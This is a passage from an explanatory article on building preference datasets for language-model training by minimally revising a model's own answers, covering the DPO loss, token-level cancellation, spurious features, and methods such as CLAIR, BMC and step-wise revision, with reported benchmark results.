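# Building Preference Datasets by Minimally Revising a Model's Own Answers

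## Preference pairs and the case for small differences

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two answers and a label that records which answer is better. Developers of large language models use such datasets late in training, after a model has learned to write fluent text, to make its answers more correct, more helpful or safer. Usually the two answers come from separate attempts at the prompt. Another method is to take an answer that the model wrote, change only what is wrong with it, and use the original as the worse answer and the edited version as the better one. The argument for this method is that the model learns the correction and little else from such a pair, while two separate attempts differ in many ways unrelated to quality.

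### Policies, judges and pairs

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability that the model writes a particular answer is the product of the probabilities it assigns to that answer's tokens. Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers. They write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

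Developers usually begin shaping a policy with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect good answers and adjust $\theta$ to make those answers more probable. SFT involves no comparison, so the model gets no examples of what to avoid, and somebody has to write the good answers first. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers.

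A preference pair is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, a preferred answer ($w$ for winner) and a rejected answer ($l$ for loser). The judge is the person or model that decides which answer is preferred. Today the judge is often another language model, which can make mistakes. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists length and formatting among the superficial features that sway such judges.

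The source of the answers also matters. An answer is on-policy if the policy is likely to write it, most clearly when the policy did write it. An answer is off-policy if the policy would almost never write it, which is usually true of text by a person or a different model. This is a matter of degree, and even a light edit can make an answer much more off-policy. If the policy gave the original word a probability of 0.5 and gives its replacement 0.001, the substitution makes the answer up to and including that word 500 times less probable.

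### The DPO loss

Before 2023 the standard way to learn from preference pairs took two stages. Developers first trained a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score $r(x, y)$, and then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce high-scoring answers. The Bradley–Terry model related scores to preferences by setting the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ to $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The reinforcement learning stage also penalized the policy for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, and a constant $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty.

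Rafailov and colleagues showed how to skip the reward model. For any reward $r$, a known formula gives the policy $\pi_r$ that best trades reward against drift. At a given prompt and answer,

$$\pi_r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{\,r/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But solve the equation for $r$ and the result is $\beta \log(\pi_r / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the second part depends only on the prompt. Subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt and it drops out. What survives is the implicit reward, in which both probabilities are again those of answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

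$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The implicit reward measures how far training has moved the probability of an answer. It starts at zero because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become ten times as probable has an implicit reward of about 0.23.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this quantity into the Bradley–Terry formula and asks for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded preferences most probable. For one pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is

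$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

and the loss for a dataset is the average over its pairs. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At the start it is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69; as the margin grows, the loss falls towards zero. Each training step pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The strength of the push is largest on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks the wrong way round, and it fades once the margin is wide. Only the margin enters the loss. Nothing in the formula requires the preferred answer's own probability to rise.

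DPO is no longer new, but it is still widely used. Curci and colleagues say this is because it takes less compute than methods that generate new answers throughout training, works on tasks where no program can check an answer, and provides a better starting point than SFT alone for later reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can.

### Four ways to make a pair

The loss can be applied to any preference pair, however it was made. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways of making such pairs.

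- A revised pair starts with an answer from the policy, which becomes the rejected answer. A reviser, either a person or a model, edits it, and the edited version is the preferred answer. In CLAIR, the procedure that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose, the reviser is a stronger model with instructions to improve the answer while changing little.
- An on-policy sampled pair consists of two answers that the policy wrote independently to the same prompt. A judge then ranks them.
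- An off-policy sampled pair also gets its ranking from a judge, but models other than the policy wrote both answers.
- A stronger-model pair sets the policy's answer, as the rejected one, against an answer that a stronger model wrote from scratch.

For sampled pairs, someone compares the two texts and labels the better one. For revised pairs and stronger-model pairs, the label is set by how each text was produced, so a bad revision is still labeled as the preferred answer unless someone checks it.

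The recipes also produce answers with different probabilities under the policy. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured these probabilities for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Both answers were likely in on-policy sampled pairs, and both were unlikely in off-policy pairs. In revised pairs and stronger-model pairs, the rejected answer was likely and the preferred answer was unlikely. This makes stronger-model pairs a useful comparison for CLAIR. Their rejected answers come from the same source as CLAIR's, and their preferred answers come from an equally strong model, but the two answers do not share text the way they do in a CLAIR pair.

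### What a label leaves out

A preference label records which of two answers is better, but not why. Suppose the preferred answer gets a date right that the rejected one gets wrong, but is also longer, uses bullet points and opens with a compliment. A person who reads both can guess that the date decided the matter. The loss does not separate the date from the other differences. It falls whether the policy becomes more accurate about dates or more likely to open with a compliment, because either change widens the margin on this pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write that losses of this kind "exploit any difference" between the two answers.

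Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, make this exact for a simplified policy, one in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt. They divide the features into core ones, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which do not. The margin on a pair is then

$$\beta\,\big(\tilde\theta_c \cdot \Delta\phi_c + \tilde\theta_s \cdot \Delta\phi_s\big)$$

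where $\Delta\phi_c$ and $\Delta\phi_s$ are the differences between the two answers in core and spurious features, and $\tilde\theta_c$ and $\tilde\theta_s$ are the amounts by which training has changed the weights on them. The loss depends on the sum alone. A policy can therefore lower it by putting weight on spurious features, and there are two situations in which this pays. In one, the preferred answers simply have more of the feature on average. In the other, the feature travels with a core one, as when correct answers also tend to run longer, and it picks up some of the credit.

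This formula shows why small differences help. If a revision leaves the tone, layout and length of an answer unchanged, then $\Delta\phi_s$ is zero, the second term disappears, and training on the pair does not change the spurious weights. A policy that already overvalues bullet points will therefore keep doing so. To reduce such a preference, Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs that differ only in spurious features and in which each answer wins half the time.

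Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tested whether real language models, which are not weighted sums of fixed features, pick up irrelevant differences from their training pairs. They listed 21 irrelevant features, including writing style, tone and sarcasm, and had a language model name the three most prominent differences within each of 200 training pairs. They then had it compare the policy's answers to new prompts before and after DPO in the same way. The two distributions of differences were similar for both relevant and irrelevant features, so the policy had changed in roughly the ways that the training pairs differed. Even in the better datasets, only about 42% of the prominent differences were both relevant and in the right direction. The same model labelled both sets of differences, so any tendency to over-report a feature such as tone would make the distributions look more similar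 than they are.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying case. After an SFT model was trained on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, it resisted jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) less well than before. The dataset's creators presumably did not intend this.

### Which tokens count

The argument so far concerns features such as tone and length. It has a counterpart at the level of tokens, and there some of it becomes arithmetic. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each in the context of everything before it. So the margin is also a sum. Let $p_t(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives to token $t$ of answer $y$ in its context, and $q_t(y)$ the probability that the reference model gives to the same token. The change that training has made to the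 token's log-probability is

$$d_t(y) = \log p_t(y) - \log q_t(y)$$

and so

$$\text{margin} = \beta \Big( \sum_t d_t(y_w) - \sum_t d_t(y_l) \Big)$$

For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of Australia and its location. The policy answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney, in the south-east of the country", and a reviser replaces Sydney with Canberra. The words "The capital of Australia is" follow the same text in both answers, so their $d_t$ terms are the same in both sums and cancel exactly in the subtraction. This holds for both the margin and the gradient at every step of training. The model's internal state is also the same until the answers differ, and *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds its analysis of answers that share a beginning on this fact.

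The city names come next, and they do not cancel. They are what the pair is about.

The phrase "in the south-east of the country" appears in both answers, but it follows Canberra in one and Sydney in the other, so its terms cancel only to the extent that training changes its probability equally in the two contexts. If training raised the probability of "south-east" slightly more after Canberra than after Sydney, that difference stays in the margin.

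After the first difference between two answers, the tokens they share cancel only approximately in DPO, and Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, think this is often not good enough. They work with structured records, in which the preferred and rejected outputs share nearly all their punctuation and field names and differ in a few labels. The tokens that determine whether a record is correct make up about 20% of the output in one of their datasets and 13% in the other. Many of the other tokens leave small remainders, and the measurements in the paper show that a substantial part of ordinary DPO's updates goes to tokens that don't affect correctness. Fodeh and colleagues call this gradient dilution. The position of the edit matters because the remainders come from the tokens after it. In a 300-token answer, a correction at token 280 leaves 20 tokens that might contribute noise, while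 a correction at token 5 leaves 295.

One drawback of exact cancellation is that when the policy gives a correct word in the shared opening a low probability, a revised pair does not directly raise it.

Sampled pairs are still worse in this respect, because two independent answers tend to diverge within a few words and almost nothing cancels exactly. As a result, every token of the rejected answer contributes to the penalty, including valid facts and correct intermediate sums, as Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) describe in *GAW-PO*. In a revised pair, the correct sums usually appear in both answers, so the loss raises the probability of those steps in one answer and lowers it in the other, and most of the penalty on them cancels.

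Many developers now use a version of DPO that divides each answer's implicit reward by its length in tokens, as Curci and colleagues do. If the revision changes the length, the shared opening no longer cancels exactly, because its contribution is divided by a different length in each answer. If the rejected answer has 200 tokens and the revision has 220, about 9% of the opening's weight in the rejected answer remains.

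### Chance patterns in 100 pairs

To see how irrelevant differences can mislead, we can imagine 100 preference pairs in which every preferred answer is better for the same good reason. The answers also differ in irrelevant features, and in each pair a fair coin decides whether a given feature favours the preferred or the rejected answer. We call a feature misleading if it favours the preferred answer in 60 or more pairs.

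For one feature the chance of this is about 2.8%. If the answers differ in 20 irrelevant features, the chance that at least one is misleading is $1 - (1 - 0.028)^{20}$, or about 44%. If they differ in only 2, it is about 6%. This is the multiple comparisons problem, in which running more tests makes a false positive more likely. Twenty is a plausible number, since Huang and Goyal listed 21 by hand.

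The calculation makes assumptions that real data will violate. It treats the features as independent, but long answers also tend to have more headings, and correlated features act like fewer features, which lowers the 44%. It also assumes that each feature is equally likely to favor either answer in a pair, with no ties. Finally, it uses only 100 pairs. With the 32,000 pairs that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used, chance alone would nearly always leave a single feature within about half a percentage point of 50%. Chance patterns are a danger for small datasets and for small subsets of large ones, such as the hundred pairs about chess.

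### Patterns that more data does not remove

The fair coin is the assumption that fails most seriously, because more data does nothing to repair it. Curci and colleagues propose a test for a clean dataset: a rule that looks only at one irrelevant feature should pick the preferred answer half the time. They then work out what happens when one fixed model always writes the preferred answers and another always writes the rejected ones. If the first model shows the feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the second in a share $p_r$, the accuracy of the rule is

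$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the model that writes the preferred answers uses bullet points in 70% of them and the other model does so in 30%, then choosing the answer with bullet points is right 70% of the time, however many pairs the dataset contains. Averages can also hide such shortcuts. A feature may be more common in preferred answers in mathematics and in rejected answers in conversation, so that it looks harmless overall while the policy learns both shortcuts.

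Stronger-model pairs have this structure because the roles never change. On-policy sampled pairs don't, because one model wrote both answers, though a judge that prefers longer answers can bring the imbalance back. For revised pairs, $p_c - p_r$ is the share of answers to which the reviser adds the feature minus the share from which the reviser removes it. If a reviser adds bullet points to 4 answers in 100 and never removes any, the rule has an accuracy of 52%, which is much better than 70%. But in those 4 pairs the bullet points are always in the preferred answer, so a model trained on the pairs can still learn the reviser's consistent habits.

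Curci and colleagues also trained models on such data, including OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model. A dataset built with many models and a judge raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points, while datasets that each used one fixed pair of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The fixed-pair datasets lacked both the judge and the variety of models, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. However, adding more models without a judge closed part of the gap for most of the models they tested, which suggests that the systematic differences cause at least part of it.

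None of this establishes that revised pairs train better models. The argument concerns what a loss could exploit, and experiments are needed to measure how much a real policy does exploit. Differences can also be too small. Huang and Goyal sampled several answers from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and paired the two most alike, regardless of how much they differed in quality. Training on those pairs raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's, from 12.6% to 14.8%. The rate reached 22.4% when the selection also took the gap in quality into account. Choosing for likeness alone had removed useful differences along with the noise. A reviser tries to create useful differences, but a revision that fixes nothing also produces two similar answers with no useful difference between them.

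## Revising answers with a stronger model

The most common reviser is a language model stronger than the policy. It must improve the answer while leaving alone whatever was already good. Strong models tend to improve answers well but also change the good parts, so the results depend heavily on the instructions they get.

### The CLAIR procedure

CLAIR stands for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built their pairs in four steps.

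1. Choose a prompt. They drew 32,000 at random from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that covers many subjects.
2. Have the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answer the prompt once.
3. Give the prompt and the answer to the reviser, GPT-4 Turbo, along with its instructions.
4. Store the original and the revision as a pair.

A short set of instructions casts the reviser as a teacher and the policy's answer as a student's work. The reviser must "minimally improve" the answer so that it is clearer, more correct and more engaging. It must copy every part that it does not correct, and it must not hint that the new text is a revision. Before writing the new answer, the reviser reasons step by step about what to improve, under a separate label so that a program can remove the reasoning.

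The stronger model must not hint that it has revised an answer. Otherwise, some preferred answers would open with a phrase like "Here is the corrected version", and the policy could learn to announce corrections to mistakes that nobody had made.

Asking the reviser for more engaging text makes it harder to keep the changes small. A wrong date has one fix, but a reviser can make almost any sentence livelier. If it does so in every answer, the revised answers will be consistently livelier than the originals, and more data will not remove that pattern. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues gave the same three criteria to the judge that ranked their on-policy sampled pairs, which keeps the comparison between the datasets fair. A developer who only wants errors fixed could drop the engagement criterion.

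They also threw out revisions that ignored the required format or changed the length too much, mostly because the reviser had misunderstood the prompt. This left about 29,000 pairs. In the example they print, the policy had miscounted some restaurants in Paris, and the reviser corrected the count from 2 to 3, improved some details and kept the outline. The two answers in each pair were more alike, by simple measures of shared text, than those from the other three recipes. These pairs also produced the largest benchmark gain in the paper, though with a loss other than DPO.

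The open-source library distilabel includes a ready-made step for this pipeline. Argilla's documentation page *CLAIR* describes the step, which takes a task and an answer and returns the revision, the reasoning behind it and the revising model's name. Argilla's tutorial *Contrastive Learning From AI Revisions (CLAIR)* runs the step on ten answers from the dataset that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues released.

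The example on the first of those pages shows, probably unintentionally, how revision can make an answer worse. The question is how many gaps there are between the Earth and the Moon. The student's answer is that there are none, because gravity holds the Moon in orbit about 384,400 kilometers away. The reviser, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, describes this answer as clear and concise but still edits all three paragraphs. It changes "no gaps" to "no physical gaps or empty spaces", which is false, since nearly all of the space between the two is empty. It also changes another sentence to deny any "significant separation" between them. A dataset built this way would record the worse answer as the preferred one. The prompt is partly responsible, because it requires an improvement every time, with no option to leave a good answer unchanged.

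### Using a better answer as a guide

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reviser a reference answer so that it doesn't have to work out for itself what is wrong. They start from an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and have the reviser edit the worse answer using the better one as a guide. They then use the edited version as the preferred answer, keep the unedited worse answer as the rejected one, and discard the original better answer. Their method, BMC (bridging and modeling correlations), also changes the loss.

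For question answering and mathematics, the worse answers came from the policy and the better ones were the reference answers in the training data. Jiang and colleagues instructed a preview version of GPT-4 to change as few words as possible to bring the policy's answer into line with the reference, and to reply "None" if the answer was already good enough. The CLAIR prompt doesn't offer this option. GPT-4 often gave this reply, and Jiang and colleagues dropped 31% of the pairs for question answering and 43% of those for mathematics. They dropped the same pairs from the unrevised data to keep the comparison fair.

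The data for general instruction following came from UltraFeedback, where other models had written both answers. The edit still makes the two answers alike, but they are not a revised pair in the strict sense, because the edit corrects another model's mistake, which the policy might never have made.

### Extra weight on the edited tokens

Jiang and colleagues argue that DPO, which counts every token equally, gives too little emphasis to the few tokens that an edit changed. They use a standard edit-distance algorithm to find those tokens and multiply each one's contribution by a weight. With $d_t$ as the change that training has made to a token's log-probability, the margin becomes

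$$\beta \Big( \sum_t \lambda_t(y_w)\, d_t(y_w) - \sum_t \lambda_t(y_l)\, d_t(y_l) \Big)$$

The weight $\lambda_t$ is 1 for tokens that the two answers share. For a token that differs, it depends on the probability $p_t$ that the policy currently gives that token:

$$\lambda_t = 1 + \min\!\left(\frac{1}{p_t},\, \delta\right)$$

Since $p_t$ is at most 1, an edited token always counts at least double. The constant $\delta$ caps the weight, and Jiang and colleagues set it between 2 and 3. With $\delta = 3$, a token of probability 0.9 gets a weight of about 2.1, a token of probability 0.5 gets 3, and any token of probability below one third gets the maximum of 4. The gradient computation treats the weights as constants, so training does not push the policy to reduce the loss by changing them.

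The reason for the formula in the preferred answer is that the policy has not yet learned the corrections to which it assigns a low probability.

For the rejected answer, the formula puts most of the penalty on the start of a mistake, rather than on the wrong tokens that the policy was most confident about. Jiang and colleagues looked at the probabilities inside wrong passages and found that the first token was usually unlikely and the later ones were much more likely. If a model writes "New South Wales" where the right answer is Victoria, the mistake happens at "New". After that, "South Wales" is almost automatic, and making the model less likely to write it there would only make it worse at geography.

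The shared opening of two answers still cancels because its tokens have a weight of 1 on both sides. Shared tokens after the edit don't fully cancel, but what remains now counts for less relative to the correction, which partly solves the gradient dilution that Fodeh and colleagues describe. The weighting adds less than 1% to the training time.

### Results on the models of 2024

Jiang and colleagues tested the data and the loss separately, which makes their paper more useful than most on this subject. The first two columns below each give Llama-2-7B's average accuracy, in percent, over four benchmarks. The last two give Llama-3-8B's win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, as decided by a judge model. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for length, unlike the Arena-Hard ones.

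| Training | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.0 | 47.6 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| DPO, original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| DPO, revised pairs | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Weighted loss, original pairs | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 17.9 |
| Weighted loss, revised pairs | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 18.1 |

These models are several generations old, and current ones score far higher, so only the gaps between the rows are still of interest.

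With plain DPO, revising the data added 2.1 points in question answering and 0.8 in mathematics. The mathematics gain is small. On GSM8k, one of the four mathematics benchmarks, the gain was 1.3 points, while the sampling error on a single score is about 1.4 points because the benchmark has 1,319 questions.

The 4.6-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 comes from the benchmark's length correction. Without it, the win rate fell slightly, from 14.8% to 14.4%. The answers became about a quarter shorter, and the judge chose them about as often as it had chosen the longer ones, so the correction raised the score. Arena-Hard makes no such correction, and the score there fell by 0.8 points. With Mistral-7B, another small model, the revised pairs raised both scores, from 15.1 to 18.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 13.6 to 15.9 on Arena-Hard.

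The clearest effect for Llama-3-8B was that the policy stopped padding its answers. Jiang and colleagues credit the revised data with this, and one would expect it if the original pairs had been training the policy to favor longer answers. Less padding is a real benefit, but it is different from giving better answers.

The full method also worked on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, where it beat plain DPO trained on the original pairs by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.3 on Arena-Hard. The two approaches differ in both data and loss, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

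### Which answer to edit

A developer with a better and a worse answer could also make a new rejected answer by worsening the better one. Jiang and colleagues tried both this and improving the worse answer, with and without the other answer as a guide, and used the weighted loss each time.

| Edit | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the worse answer, with a guide | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
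| Improve the worse answer, no guide | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Degrade the better answer, with a guide | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Degrade the better answer, no guide | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |
| No edit | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |

Improving the worse answer works better than degrading the better one. In mathematics, degrading the better answer helped the policy no more than leaving the pairs unedited. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at writing convincing mistakes because they have been trained to produce good text. Similarity scores support this, since the improved answers scored 0.88 for similarity in meaning to the real better answers, while the degraded ones scored only 0.73 against the real worse answers. A second reason probably applies in question answering and mathematics, where the policy wrote the worse answers itself. Degrading replaces the policy's own mistakes with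 ones the reviser invented, so training penalizes text that the policy was already unlikely to write.

The guide improved results in all three columns, most of all in instruction following, where it added 2.6 points. Jiang and colleagues say that without it, the reviser is more likely to change things in the wrong direction. Revision without a guide, the setup closest to CLAIR, still beats the unedited pairs in all three columns, so revising is worthwhile even when no guide is available, though a guide is worth using when there is one.

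The reviser can also write its own guide. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) have a stronger model answer the prompt from scratch, explain why the rejected answer falls short of its own, and then edit the rejected answer as little as possible to reach the same quality. In their example, the question is how to get the last element of a list in Python. The rejected answer recommends `L[0]`, which returns the first element, and the reviser changes only the index, giving `L[-1]`. The reviser's own answer is a sentence about negative indexing that shares almost no wording with either version.

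Zhou and colleagues use their pairs to train reward models. With GPT-4o as the stronger model, the average score on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 70.3 for standard training to 79.5, but the method also changes the loss in two ways, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from revision. They discard revisions that change too little or that the stronger model scores as barely better, which removes edits that fix nothing. However, setting the minimum change too high would also discard a correction as short as the one in their example. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, from a 2026 project on how automated tutors should respond to students' errors, also follows CLAIR.

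### How much to revise

Not every pair needs to be revised. Jiang and colleagues varied the share of the data they revised and found that the first 20% brought the largest improvement and that going beyond 80% added almost nothing. Revision was also fairly cheap, even at 2024 prices. They estimated that it cost $44 for 15,732 question-answering pairs, $228 for 40,000 mathematics pairs and $876 for 61,135 instruction-following pairs (about 1.4 cents each).

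How similar the two answers should be is a harder question. If small differences were good in themselves, the most similar pairs in an ordinary dataset should be the best to train on. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance (0 means identical), split them into six equal groups, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each group separately.

| Average edit distance | AlpacaEval 2 score |
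|---|---|
| 0.57 | 7.7 |
| 0.70 | 9.5 |
| 0.73 | 10.5 |
| 0.76 | 10.0 |
| 0.83 | 8.6 |
| 0.95 | 7.9 |

Training on the most similar pairs worked worst, barely changing the policy's starting score of 7.5, and pairs in the middle of the similarity range worked best. This fits Huang and Goyal's result for pairs chosen by similarity alone.

Revision helped in all six groups. In the third, it reduced the average distance from 0.73 to 0.56 and raised the score from 10.5 to 12.5. The closest group of original pairs had almost the same distance but scored 7.7. The two groups have different prompts, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the large gap suggests that the policy learns from edits that target a fault, and that similarity alone helps little.

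The revised pairs do not support a simple rule that closer is better either. The fourth group had a distance of 0.61 after revision and scored 14.3, while the first had a distance of 0.45 and scored 10.8. Models also seem to follow instructions to make minimal changes loosely, since even in the closest group the revised answers were far from the originals.

### Choosing and instructing the reviser

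The reviser does not have to be the strongest model available, at least when it has a guide. Jiang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model, and scores fell only slightly, from 65.1 to 64.6 in question answering, from 49.6 to 49.4 in mathematics, and from 22.4 to 21.8 on AlpacaEval 2. They did not repeat this test without the guide, where the reviser's own knowledge would matter more.

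Fixing errors and keeping edits small are separate abilities. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured both on 400 short Python functions. They inserted one or two small bugs into working code, so they knew the smallest possible repair, which was a single token in half of the cases. They then asked models to fix the functions and measured how much code each model changed beyond that repair.

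Most models changed far more code than necessary. To fix a function that needed a correction to one line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding checks and conversions that no test required. GPT-5.5, on its high reasoning setting, repaired 82% of the functions but made more than four times as many excess changes as Claude Opus 4.7. Larger models did not reliably make fewer excess changes. In one family of open models, the 32-billion-parameter version made more than the 14-billion-parameter version. More reasoning helped some models and made others worse.

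When Zhu and colleagues added a clause telling the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, average excess editing fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131 on their scale, and the share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. The CLAIR and BMC prompts both contain a similar clause, and these results suggest keeping it.

Code is a special case because tests can confirm that a small repair is enough, and model rankings go out of date within months. But the method also works for other kinds of text. A developer could insert known errors into good answers, give them to several candidate revisers, and see which one fixes the errors and leaves the rest unchanged.

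Training can also teach a model to revise carefully. Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate minimal repairs. It then fixed 93% of functions with the kinds of bug it had trained on but only 46% of those with other kinds. When trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded passing the tests and penalized excess changes, the model fixed 78% of the functions with unfamiliar bugs and kept its edits small.

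### Revising one step at a time

Recent models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which makes it awkward to revise the whole text. If the policy makes a mistake early on, everything after it may depend on that mistake, and a reviser that corrects it has to rewrite the rest too. Several papers from late 2026 avoid this by revising only a small part of the text.

In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the reviser fixes the first mistake, and the policy continues writing from the corrected text. If the policy makes another mistake, the reviser corrects that too. The task was to follow instructions about the reasoning itself, such as reasoning in Chinese or avoiding commas, and the reviser was a mixture of GPT-5 and simple scripts. The corrections averaged less than two tokens, and almost all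 of the remaining text was the policy's own.

They trained Qwen3-32B to imitate only the corrected tokens, with a penalty that kept the rest of its behavior close to the original model's. The share of reasoning traces that followed the instruction rose from 13% to 87%, but only to 40% when the model imitated the same corrected traces in full. Imitating answers that GPT-5 wrote from scratch raised the share to 92% but lowered accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems from 61% to 43%, compared with 57% after training on the edits. When the reviser kept correcting new answers throughout training, 97% of traces followed the instruction and accuracy was 59%.

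None of this is preference training, because the loss doesn't use rejected answers. Yakovleva and colleagues write out a DPO version but leave the comparison to future work.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Revise Reasoning with Segment-wise On-Policy Distillation*, use preference pairs. When the policy gets a problem wrong, they pick out sentences where it was especially uncertain about what to write next. A stronger model rewrites the reasoning from one of those sentences onwards. If its solution is correct, the first sentence of the rewrite becomes the preferred answer and the policy's own sentence becomes the rejected one. Both sentences follow the same text and the pair ends there, so no shared tokens after the edit add noise to the margin.

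The rewrites are not minimal, since the stronger model may take a different approach to the problem. Zhang and colleagues also keep a second loss in which the stronger model scores the policy's other tokens one by one. Compared with the second loss alone, using both losses raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 52.2% to 55.7%, but lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500, another mathematics benchmark, by 1.6 points.

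*Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026) uses the stronger model to score the policy's tokens instead of writing a revision. The stronger model's prompt contains a reference solution, the policy's wrong solution, and an instruction to copy the wrong solution word for word except where it has errors. The training program then records the probability that the stronger model assigns to each token the policy wrote. This probability should be high for tokens the stronger model would copy and low for tokens it would replace. The method gives a signal for every token, but it produces no revised text for a person to check.

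### A worked revision

Suppose the prompt is "How long does sunlight take to reach Earth?" and the policy answers:

> Light takes about 8 seconds to travel from the Sun to Earth, a distance of about 150 million kilometers. If the Sun went dark, we would not notice for another 8 seconds.

The reviser first works out what is wrong. The distance is right. Light covers about 300,000 kilometers per second, so the journey takes about 500 seconds, which is a little over 8 minutes. The number 8 can stay and the unit has to change, in both sentences:

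> Light takes about 8 minutes to travel the roughly 150 million kilometers from the Sun to Earth. If the Sun went dark, we would not notice for about 8 minutes.

This changes 2 of the 32 words. Correcting only the first sentence would be a smaller edit, but the answer would then contradict itself, so the smallest acceptable edit must also correct whatever follows from the error. A reviser might also write "8 minutes and 20 seconds" or add a sentence about the speed of light. Either change could improve the answer, but it would also teach the policy to be more precise or to write more, even though the original answer's precision and length weren't the problem.

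The table below applies the BMC weights with $\delta = 3$, using made-up but plausible probabilities for the policy at the start of training.

| Token | Answer | Policy's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "minutes" | Preferred | 0.30 | 4.00 |
| First "seconds" | Rejected | 0.60 | 2.67 |
| Second "minutes" | Preferred | 0.95 | 2.05 |
| Second "seconds" | Rejected | 0.95 | 2.05 |

All other tokens have a weight of 1, and the opening words "Light takes about 8" cancel. The policy predicts the second unit easily in both versions, because it only repeats the first. Most of the extra weight therefore falls on the first unit, where the policy has to recall the fact. If training corrects the first unit, the second will usually be correct too.

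## Revising answers by hand or with the model itself

A developer whose model is already among the best has no stronger model to revise its answers, so the reviser has to be a person or the policy itself. People can check an answer against a picture, a style guide or real-world facts, but they are slow and expensive. The policy is cheaper and always available, but because it made the mistake, it usually needs outside help to find it.

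### Human corrections of image descriptions

Models that take images as well as text often describe things that are not in the picture, an error called hallucination. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct such errors by hand. The policy was Muffin, an open model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. The annotators replaced the wrong passages in its answers to about 1,400 prompts and left the rest alone. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. Most corrections concerned objects (41%), positions (20%) or numbers (17%).

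Yu and colleagues preferred corrections to rankings for two reasons. Long descriptions tend to contain different errors, and annotators often could not agree on which of two was better. A ranking also doesn't supply the right answer. If both descriptions misread a clock, the label shows only which description is better, and neither gives the correct time.

Their loss gives extra weight to the corrected passages, as BMC does, but with one constant $\gamma$ for every changed token. With $d_t$ again as the change that training has made to a token's log-probability, the implicit reward of an answer becomes

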